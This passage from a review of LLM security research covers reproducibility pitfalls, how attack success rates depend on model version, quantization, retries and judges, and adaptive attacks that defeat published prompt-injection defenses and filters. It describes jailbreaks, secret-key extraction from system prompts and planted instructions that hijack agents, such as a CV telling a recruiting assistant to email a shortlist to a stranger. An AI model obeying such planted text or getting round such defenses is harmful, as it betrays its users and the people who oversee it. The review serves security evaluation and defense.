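| Data leakage | 15 | 5 | 27 | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | 14 | 19 | 1 | 34 | 5 |
| Context truncation | 14 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | 13 | 5 | 5 | 23 | 5 |

Model ambiguity means that a paper does not identify the model precisely enough for others to test the same one. A vendor may sell several versions under one name, and a downloadable model may exist in several compressed forms.

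Data leakage occurs when a model has already seen the test material during training, so it may do well from memory. To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues trained a model to spot vulnerable code and included a fifth of the test examples in its training data. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by between 0.08 and 0.11.

Most cases of leakage in the table are labelled only "likely", which the reviewers used when, for example, a test set was public before a model's training data ended. Evertz and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of leakage in seven existing models. They gave each model the first half of 100 code functions and 100 programmers' notes from a public collection of vulnerabilities and asked for the rest, but no model reproduced any of them. A model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, but the result suggests that some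 of the 27 likely cases may be false alarms.

Researchers commit the surrogate fallacy when they make claims about models they did not test. For example, they may attack a small model on their own computer and conclude that a large commercial one has the same flaw. This matters for disclosure because someone who wrongly assumes that a flaw transfers will report it to vendors whose models do not have it.

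Context truncation occurs when an input is too long for the model and the software cuts off the end. This mainly affects research that uses models to find bugs. About half the vulnerable functions in three common test sets are too long for a model limited to 512 tokens, and 8 of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one such model. Those models may never have received the faulty line they were supposed to find.

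Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of results to change with the wording of an instruction. A researcher who uses one fixed prompt for every model may end up measuring which model that prompt suits.

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present. This is less serious than it sounds, because each paper was checked for nine pitfalls. If the pitfalls had occurred independently at the rates the reviewers found, only one or two papers would have avoided them all. Model ambiguity, which affected 62 papers, makes the biggest difference to this estimate. Without it, about ten papers would have been free of pitfalls on the same assumption.

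More worrying, the papers discussed only 41 of the 261 pitfalls (15.7%) that were at least likely to be present. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, such as leakage in a commercial model whose training data are secret, but a paper can mention the risk in one sentence. Naming the exact model version is nearly as easy, yet none of the papers that failed to do so acknowledged it.

A paper can have a pitfall and still reach a correct conclusion. Evertz and colleagues chose not to say which papers had which pitfalls, so readers can't use the review to discount particular results.

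Only 38 of the 72 papers concern the security or safety of LLMs themselves. The other 34 use LLMs as tools for other security work, such as finding or repairing bugs in ordinary software. On average, the 38 papers fully showed about 20% of the nine pitfalls, compared with 28% for papers on repairing vulnerabilities and 15% for papers on fuzzing (testing software with large numbers of unusual inputs).

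All 72 papers date from 2023 and 2024. Of the 863 papers in which Iyer and colleagues found attacks, 624 are newer. Many of those appeared outside the eight conferences, and nobody has checked the newer papers for the same pitfalls on this scale. Researchers may have learned from earlier mistakes, or the rush to publish may have made things worse.

### How much the model version matters

Evertz and colleagues tested whether model ambiguity can change a result. They put a secret key in a model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential and tried about 1,000 times to extract it, using 16 types of attack. They reported the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. Their judge was a simple rule that an attack succeeded if the key appeared in the output.

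The attack success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 4.6% on the November 2023 version and 16.1% on the January 2024 version. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure, and readers could not have told which version it tested. Differences between versions of other OpenAI models were much smaller. The two versions of GPT-4 had rates of 9.6% and 8.1%, and three versions of GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 1.8% to 2.3%. With 1,000 attempts per version, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. Failing to name the version can therefore matter a great deal, though the experiment does not show that it usually does.

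In a separate test, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published method for detecting hate speech. The original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used. Accuracy was 89% with one version and 77% with another. The share of hateful posts it caught fell from 82% to 41%, apparently because the second version applied a stricter definition of hate.

Models that anyone can download raise a similar problem. Quantization stores a model's internal numbers with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper computers. Evertz and colleagues ran the same secret-key test on quantized models from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. The table gives the ASR for some settings.

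| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

According to the paper, heavily quantized models seem easier to attack. This holds for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 but not for Llama 2 from Ollama, where the 2-bit version was the hardest to attack. The source can matter even more than the number of bits, since the 8-bit CodeLlama leaked its secret in 14% of attempts in one package and 63% in the other. A company that tests the original model and then installs a quantized copy to save money may have a quite different security problem from the one it measured.

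### Whether the benchmark code runs

Other researchers can repeat a test only if they can run it. In a March 2026 study, Chu and colleagues examined the code for 31 LLM safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each one, with a limit of four hours for setup and repairs, and the team kept the better of the two results.

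Chu and colleagues report that only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes and that 61% of the code collections need modification. The second figure is too high. Of the 31 benchmarks, 12 ran as supplied, 9 ran after repairs, 3 did not run at all, 3 contained data or other material but no code, and 4 had no public collection. Of the 24 that contained code, half ran as supplied and seven-eighths ran in the end. The most common obstacles were mismatched software versions and references to folders that existed only on the authors' computers.

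Thirteen of the benchmarks measure hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts, which is not normally a security problem. Of the 18 that test jailbreaks or prompt injection, 7 ran without changes and another 7 after repairs.

Repairs can waste time and also affect results. If two teams fix the same benchmark in different ways, their published scores may look comparable when they are not, and a reader would have to compare both teams' code to notice. This problem did not diminish over the two years the study covers, although installation guides became more common.

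Chu and colleagues found public code for 87% of the benchmark papers they examined, compared with 44% of 382 other papers on the same topics. Benchmark papers with code that runs had more citations per day than those with no public code, but tidier or better-maintained code made no clear difference. The reputation of a paper's best-known author had a strong correlation with citations and none with code quality. This could mean that researchers cite papers because their authors are well known, or that well-known authors choose more useful topics.

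Openness also has risks. Only 2 of the 31 benchmarks included ethical guidance with their code. The public files of JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, include 1,803 responses from successfully jailbroken models. These files let other researchers check how success was judged, but they also give anyone who downloads them harmful material that the models should have refused to write. The reasons for publishing a flaw do not necessarily justify publishing everything a model produced because of it.

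### Attack studies on agents

Research on agents is harder to repeat because an agent's behavior depends on more than the model and the prompt. Baek and colleagues point out in a September 2026 review that the same agent may act differently if its memory, its tools' responses or its exchanges with other agents change. To repeat a test exactly, another team would need a record of all of these and of the agent's permissions.

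The review selected 22 studies that carried out at least one attack on an agent and released something publicly, such as code, prompts or test data. Of these, 16 tested single agents and 6 tested groups of agents working together. Most of the attacks involved prompts, memory or tools. Fewer studies covered attacks that persist from one session to the next or ways to deceive the person who must approve an agent's actions.

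Only 7 of the 22 studies tested a defense. The other 15 each published an attack, so readers who run similar agents learn that they have a problem but get no tested advice on what to do about it.

Baek and colleagues are careful not to claim that their numbers show how common public material is, since they chose only studies that had some. They listed what each study had released but didn't run it, and the experience of Chu and colleagues suggests that some of it would need repairs. The 22 studies in Baek and colleagues' review include InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which Iyer and colleagues also audited, so the two reviews are not independent evidence that research neglects certain attacks.

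### Rebuilding published jailbreaks

The most direct way to check a published result is to repeat the work. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, first released in February, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that reads a paper on a jailbreak and writes a program to carry it out. One agent plans the program, another writes it and a third checks it against the plan. They applied the system to 30 published jailbreaks and tried to match each paper's model, test questions and way of judging success.

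On average, the reproduced success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the reported ones, because larger differences in both directions nearly cancelled out. The typical gap was nearly 6 points. For 18 of the 30 jailbreaks, the reproduced rate was within 5 points of the reported one, and for 6 it was more than 10 points away. The largest shortfall was 16 points, from 72% reported to 56% reproduced, and the largest excess was 20 points, from 68% to 88%.

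The procedure also favored higher rates. When a rebuilt jailbreak fell more than 10 points short of the original, another agent looked for mistakes and tried to correct them, and the system kept the new version only if it did at least as well. This happened for six jailbreaks. Rebuilt jailbreaks that did better than the original got no similar check. Without the extra step, the average would have been between one and two points below the papers' figures instead of slightly above them. That is still close, so the overall agreement does not depend on this step.

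A rate higher than the paper's may mean that the agents built a slightly different attack. In the case with the largest gain, the rebuilt program retried failed attempts more persistently than the original did. Its higher rate shows what an improved version can do but does not confirm the paper's figure.

For 22 of the jailbreaks, the agents could read the original authors' code, and the success rates they got averaged 2.0 points above the reported rates. The 8 that the agents rebuilt from the text alone averaged 4.5 points below. Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five of the jailbreaks both ways. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one of them, the code added 48.6 points. Fang and colleagues chose the five partly for their large gains, so they are not a random sample, but they show that a paper's text can leave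 out details that determine whether an attack works.

These results are reassuring about researchers' honesty and basic competence. If researchers had often invented results or reported lucky runs, far more of the rebuilt jailbreaks should have had success rates well below the published ones. But matching a paper's judge also copies any errors the judge makes, so the two success rates can agree and both be too high. The sampled papers also all used one of two popular sets of test questions, which probably makes them easier to reproduce than most.

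The system took an average of 28 minutes per jailbreak, which makes it practical to check new papers as they appear. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this speed also makes published jailbreaks easier to misuse. Withholding the code gives limited protection, since most of the jailbreaks the agents rebuilt from text alone worked more than three-quarters of the time.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 jailbreaks on the same 10 models, with the same questions and the same judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download. These averages also hid wide variation. On GPT-5.1, six jailbreaks never worked and one worked 94% of the time. That jailbreak never worked on GPT-OSS-120B but worked every time on another model, Qwen3-14B. Two of the six that never worked on GPT-5.1 had reported success rates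 of 94% on earlier GPT models. A vendor that receives such a paper has to test the jailbreak on its own current model, because a published success rate, even one that has been reproduced, doesn't show whether the flaw is still there.

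## What an attack success rate measures

Every attack success rate depends on the goals, settings, number of tries and judge used in the experiment. These choices can change the result more than the attack or the model does. Someone who reads that a jailbreak works 90% of the time needs to know what the experimenters chose before deciding how serious the flaw is.

### The standard experiment

A tester begins with a list of goals, such as 50 harmful requests that a model should refuse. The target is one version of the model with its settings, including the system prompt, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The attack method changes either the request, for example by rewording or translating it, or the target's settings. The tester decides how many attempts to make at each goal, collects the responses and passes them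 to a judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another model. The tester then uses a rule to combine the judge's verdicts into one figure, the attack success rate.

Under the usual rule, a goal counts as achieved if at least one attempt succeeds. For n goals and up to K attempts at each,

ASR = (number of goals with at least one success in K attempts) / n

The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of goals for which at least one attempt works. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 50 goals, and exactly one attempt works for 25 of the goals. The ASR is 50%, although only 2.5% of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. This rule suits an attacker who needs one answer and can keep trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter rule that counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds, which shows how dependable an attack is and would give 0% in this example.

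### A probability under a threat model

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability depends on a threat model, which states what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under. Those conditions include what attackers know about the defenses and how many tries they get. The 50 requests are a sample of the goals, and the judge is a proxy for the definition of success.

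Two attack success rates can show that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, only if they estimate comparable probabilities and each experiment measures its own probability accurately. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would not be a fair comparison, however many patients it enrolled.

### One response against 392

The paper's main example comes from a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and others. On a chat version of Llama 2, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's settings. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG ran 500 search steps to find text to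 add to each request, but the test then generated only one response.

If a request has a chance p of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

With p at 1% and K at 392, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%. A request that fails 99% of the time would therefore almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation, provided that the scoring model picks out a successful response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model lowered the rate only modestly compared with judging every response.

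None of this shows that GCG is the better attack. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, perhaps using 392 of the texts it produced during its search. Even then, GCG would need far more computing to prepare each try.

### How repeated tries add up

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

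The two results are compatible because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and 80 never do. The ASR is then 20% whether the attacker gets one try or 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, the ASR is still 20% for one try but almost 100% for 49. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success, which moved the model from something like the first case towards the second.

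*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the chance of success vary between requests. When requests differ, putting the average chance into the formula above gives too high a figure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw such a gap when it planted instructions in material read by agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some of the attacks must have had a much smaller chance, or none.

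Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreaks, led by Junjie Chu. They sent each request to a small Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in Chu's comparison had reached 88% on that model, and many others were below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 5-point gap means little, but a new jailbreak that gets 50 tries should at least beat 50 plain repetitions.

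*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, and one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario scored 32% with a single response. When both had at most five responses, the fictional attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

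### Judges and their errors

The same study compared three judges on eight attacks, three small models and 50 requests. The simplest judge counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3, instructed to check whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives the average ASR over the three small models.

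| Attack | Keyword list | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks according to two judges and the worst according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword list counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal. Nobody checked Qwen3's verdicts against independent labels, so the table does not show that they are always right.

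Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors when the test uses one response per goal:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true probability that an attack succeeds. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it calls successes. In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with α at 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

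| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True probability of success (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B looks more vulnerable only because the judge is more likely to label its responses harmful. A tester who knows both error rates can reverse the formula: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems. This requires separate error rates for each target, which jailbreak papers rarely report.

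Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to a jailbreak. The jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* that even a single judge can give different verdicts on the same response, depending on which description of the harmful behavior it receives.

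Repeated tries increase the effect of judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a system that never produces anything harmful still has a 98% chance of at least one flagged response in 392. This is the same calculation as for Generation Exploitation, with judge errors in place of successful attacks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judge models against human labels on 6,642 responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the response. On plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a Gemma model. These figures understate how accurate judges are in ordinary use, because people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious, easily classified refusals.

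The selection matters less for the study's finding about false positives, because an ASR counts only flagged responses as successes. One of the attacks it tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest ASR. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed. This correction can only lower an ASR, because it leaves out successes that the judge missed. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

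### Harmful prompts that broke no policy

Even if every response is judged correctly, an ASR is misleading when the requests are harmless. The 160 requests in the 2024 comparison covered 16 categories, based on the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Without any jailbreak, the models answered between 31% and 52% of them on the first try. Chouldechova and colleagues read some of the requests and found that many were harmless. One in the "adult content" category was for tips on using adult dating apps.

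A 2024 study reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities, and presented them as failures to enforce OpenAI's policy. A later review compared all ten requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time. It found that answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several of the requests asked whether the model *can* do something forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular groups, so a model could answer yes without writing any.

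ASRs are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has matched the categories for difficulty. A higher ASR for adult content than for crime may mean only that the adult requests were milder.

The requests may also differ from those people make in practice. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared requests by wording and meaning and found that those in two popular benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, since most users are not attackers. Real attack traffic would be the proper comparison, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of it.

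### What changes for agents

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In a typical test, the agent is working on a task for its user, such as ranking CVs, when it reads planted text containing a different task, such as emailing the shortlist to a stranger. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses three measures from AgentDojo: the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, the share of user tasks it completes without an attack, and the share of user tasks it completes under attack.

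A program can often judge such a test by checking which tools the agent used, but the check has to be specific. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. Many legitimate tasks needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attacker and queried the database for its user could count as hijacked. On 258 recorded runs, this rule gave an ASR of 21.7%. When Shaw also checked what the agent had asked the tool to do, the ASR was 1.2%, or three runs.

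The same benchmark had failed to deliver 39 of its 43 planted texts, yet it counted every run as an attack. An earlier evaluation had given one small model an attack success rate of 62.8%. In Shaw's corrected version, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it. That result does not show that the model is secure, because the attacks were not designed for it.

*MetaPI* (2026) reports separate success rates for all attacks and for those that may have reached the agent. Suppose an attacker plants text in 100 documents, the agent opens 50 of them, and 10 attacks succeed. The attack success rate is 10% across all attacks and 20% across those the agent read. The lower rate measures the whole system's exposure, and the higher one measures how well the agent resists text it has read.

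An attack can also fail because the agent does nothing. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero with their default instructions. In the records, they often put off financial actions when details were incomplete. The researchers then told the agents that they had enough information to act, so that the test would measure resistance to attack instead of general caution. Both settings are realistic, but their ASRs measure different things.

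An attack that fails can still harm the user, and the attack success rate (ASR) does not count that harm. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, records separately whether an attack ruined the user's task. For example, planted text may fail to make the agent buy the wrong product but still stop it from buying the right one. Defenses can also prevent an agent from doing its task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a defense can lower the ASR by refusing broadly. A recruiting assistant that opens no CVs would have an ASR of zero but could not assess applicants.

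Successful attacks also differ in the harm they do. The five attacker tasks behind CAISI's figure of 57% ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting the results for each task separately. Attempts to run a malicious program often succeeded and could do serious harm, while attempts to steal files succeeded less often but would do too much damage to ignore.

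### What a report has to state

The table combines recommendations from several of these studies. The last column lists what a test of an agent needs in addition.

| Choice | What to report | Also for agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | The exact requests and the rule that each would break | The user's tasks, the attacker's tasks and the harm each would do |
| Target | Model version, system prompt and settings | Tools, permissions and whether the agent asks before acting |
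| Attack | What the attacker knows, and the computing and other models used | Where the attacker can plant text, and whether the agent read it |
| Attempts | Tries per goal, when the tester stops, and results for plain requests with as many tries | Whether the attacker could really try again |
| Judge | Version, instructions and error rates for each target and attack | Which actions, with which details, count as success |
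| Result | Goals achieved, total goals and the margin of error | User tasks completed with and without an attack |

Testers should also keep the individual responses and records of each run. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier studies were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. Shaw found the benchmark's faults only by comparing its code with its data, because the saved results were only percentages.

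The number of tests also matters. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) had an attacking model hold a total of 15 conversations with three leading models, and it broke through in four, or 27%. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of its five conversations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 failed in one each, so the worst and best results differ by only one conversation. The attacking model also refused to write three of its attacks, all against Gemini, which may have made Gemini look safer than it is.

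Even a test with hundreds of requests can be too small to detect a real difference between models. Kaur calculates that if an old model produces harmful output 1% of the time and a new one 0.5%, a benchmark of 520 requests has only a 23% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 requests per model. These figures assume that the requests are independent, and requests written from the same template give less information than the same number of independent ones.

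An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts requests or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 requests. The company had collected five responses to each request, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate how many requests can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would see one.

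### Proof that a flaw exists

Red teaming doesn't always need to produce a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testers may only want to find examples of bad behavior, including kinds nobody had thought of, and their criticism doesn't apply to that work. A researcher who gets a recruiting assistant to follow an instruction hidden in a CV has shown that the assistant can fail in this way. A person can easily check a single response, so the researcher doesn't need an automated judge.

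A failure to find a flaw is harder to interpret. According to Kaur, no harmful responses to 520 independent requests would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate for such requests is below 0.57%. That helps rule out a common problem, but a product that receives a million similar requests a day could still give thousands of harmful answers. An expert who sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial, not 100. How much a failed attempt shows also depends on how often the method breaks systems known to be weak and how often it breaks acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure is 9 times as likely on an acceptable system as on a weak one. If it breaks 85% of acceptable systems instead, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely.

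The same result can prove that a flaw exists and suggest that it is rare. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of requests, and sees one harmful answer in 520. That answer proves the model can give one, but a 1% rate would normally produce about five, so the result favors the 0.5% rate by about 7 to 1.

A vendor can start looking for a cause with only proof that an attack works, but it needs some idea of how often the attack works to decide which of two reports to handle first. If the hidden line also works once on a rival's assistant, the finder has reason to notify the rival. To say which company's customers are at greater risk, the finder would need to test both products with the same goals, the same number of tries and a judge whose error rates are known for each product.

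## Repeat tests of published defenses, and what publication rewards

Researchers who propose a defense usually test it themselves, and they choose the attacks. Suppose a company adds a filter to its recruiting assistant and tests it on 200 CVs with hidden instructions copied from earlier papers, and the filter catches them all. If future attackers picked their wording at random from the same papers, the company could be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 1.5% of attacks. But an attacker whose first CV fails can change the wording and send another, so that estimate may not hold.

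An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense. In a full adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defense works, sees which attempts fail and keeps revising them. The results come much closer to what a company needs to know about its defense.

### What a fixed set of attacks misses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often use known attacks while building a defense and then test it on similar ones. The published sets of attacks are small, so a defense can learn their wording without learning what makes a text an attack. Defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to beat with new attacks.

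A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defense. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had no defense. Even if a filter that did nothing had been added to that agent, the rate would have been close to zero.

The same problem arose earlier with programs that classify images. A 2020 study broke 13 defenses whose designers had already run adaptive tests, so a designer's own attempt to break a defense may be too weak. In a 2025 position paper, Javier Rando and three colleagues argued that language models have made such problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. One reason, according to Nasr and colleagues, is that automated attacks are slower and less dependable against language models than against image classifiers, which a short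 program could reliably fool. Skilled people also still outperform automated attacks on language models. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

### Twelve defenses, tested again

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defenses with automated searches and human testers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The table gives the results of the automated adaptive attacks.

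| Approach | Defense | Adaptive attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Extra text in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Extra text in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
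| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defense |

These figures cannot be used to rank the defenses, because each test followed the original paper's setup and the benchmarks therefore differed. They also give little indication of how much effort a real attack would take. The attackers had a large computing budget, and the searches against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which the vendor of a real product would probably hide. Full knowledge of the defense raised the attack's success rate against MELON to 95%, from 76% with no knowledge.

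Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they object to treating a filter's score on old attacks as a measure of security.

### Limits on what an agent can do

A defense can block a harmful action without recognizing the attack. For example, a rule could restrict the recruiting assistant to emailing addresses in the employer's own records, whatever a CV contained. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting such rules outside the model. It cites Anthropic's own adaptive tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

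Several research systems restrict actions in this way. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes the agent's steps. A second model reads outside text but can't change those steps. Progent checks every tool call against rules that a model writes for the task. ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace the detail back to the user. DRIFT combines a plan with a model that checks for instructions conflicting with the user's task.

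Ma and colleagues tested all four, along with six defenses that filter text or add to the prompt. Their simulated attacker did not know which defense was in place and learned only whether each attempt had worked. Another model then wrote six revised attempts for each target. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Approach | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
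| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

DRIFT's rate more than doubled, as Protect AI's did, but it started much lower. Progent's rate under adaptive attack was 7.7%, against 52.4% for an agent with no defense. CaMeL gave the best protection overall. ROPE also did well, though some of the same researchers designed it. PIGuard's 28% is far below the 71% in the 2025 study, whose attackers had more computing power and could see the filter's scores.

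The rates also depended on how fully the user specified the task. Some users give every detail, such as a new address to enter. Others ask the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, so its actions depend on outside text. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard's rate was 17.3% on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on the most open ones. When the agent's task is to follow instructions in a document, planted text doesn't have to look like an attack. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% for every type of task.

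That protection also reduces how many tasks agents complete when they are not under attack. DRIFT cut the share completed by an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%, a loss of more than a third, while defending against a fixed attack that had succeeded 0.3% of the time. Progent and ROPE lowered the share by at most 7 percentage points, while CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models.

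Even these results may understate how much usefulness is lost when defenses are added. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defense can look both safe and useful by making the agent stick to its first plan. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require a change of plan and contain a helpful outside instruction, such as a notice to log in before paying. CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent lost much of their usefulness on these tasks, in Progent's case because it is hard to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools. PIGuard and Protect AI blocked so many helpful instructions that their agents completed almost nothing. Some of the same researchers had designed DRIFT and PIGuard, which makes the poor results more convincing.

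### The June 2026 protocol and its first results

Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools that work by restricting actions. Their protocol, released in June, calls for attackers who know the defense's rules and try several methods, including misleading the system about where a text came from and persuading the user to approve a harmful action. Under the protocol, testers should report how often attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval and how much extra computing the defense needs.

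The first run covered a small part of this plan. It tested Progent on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks each for banking, workplace chat and office work. The team ran everything three times. The average attack success rate was 25.8% with no defense. With Progent, it was 4.2% under a standard attack and 2.6% under an adaptive attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's rules.

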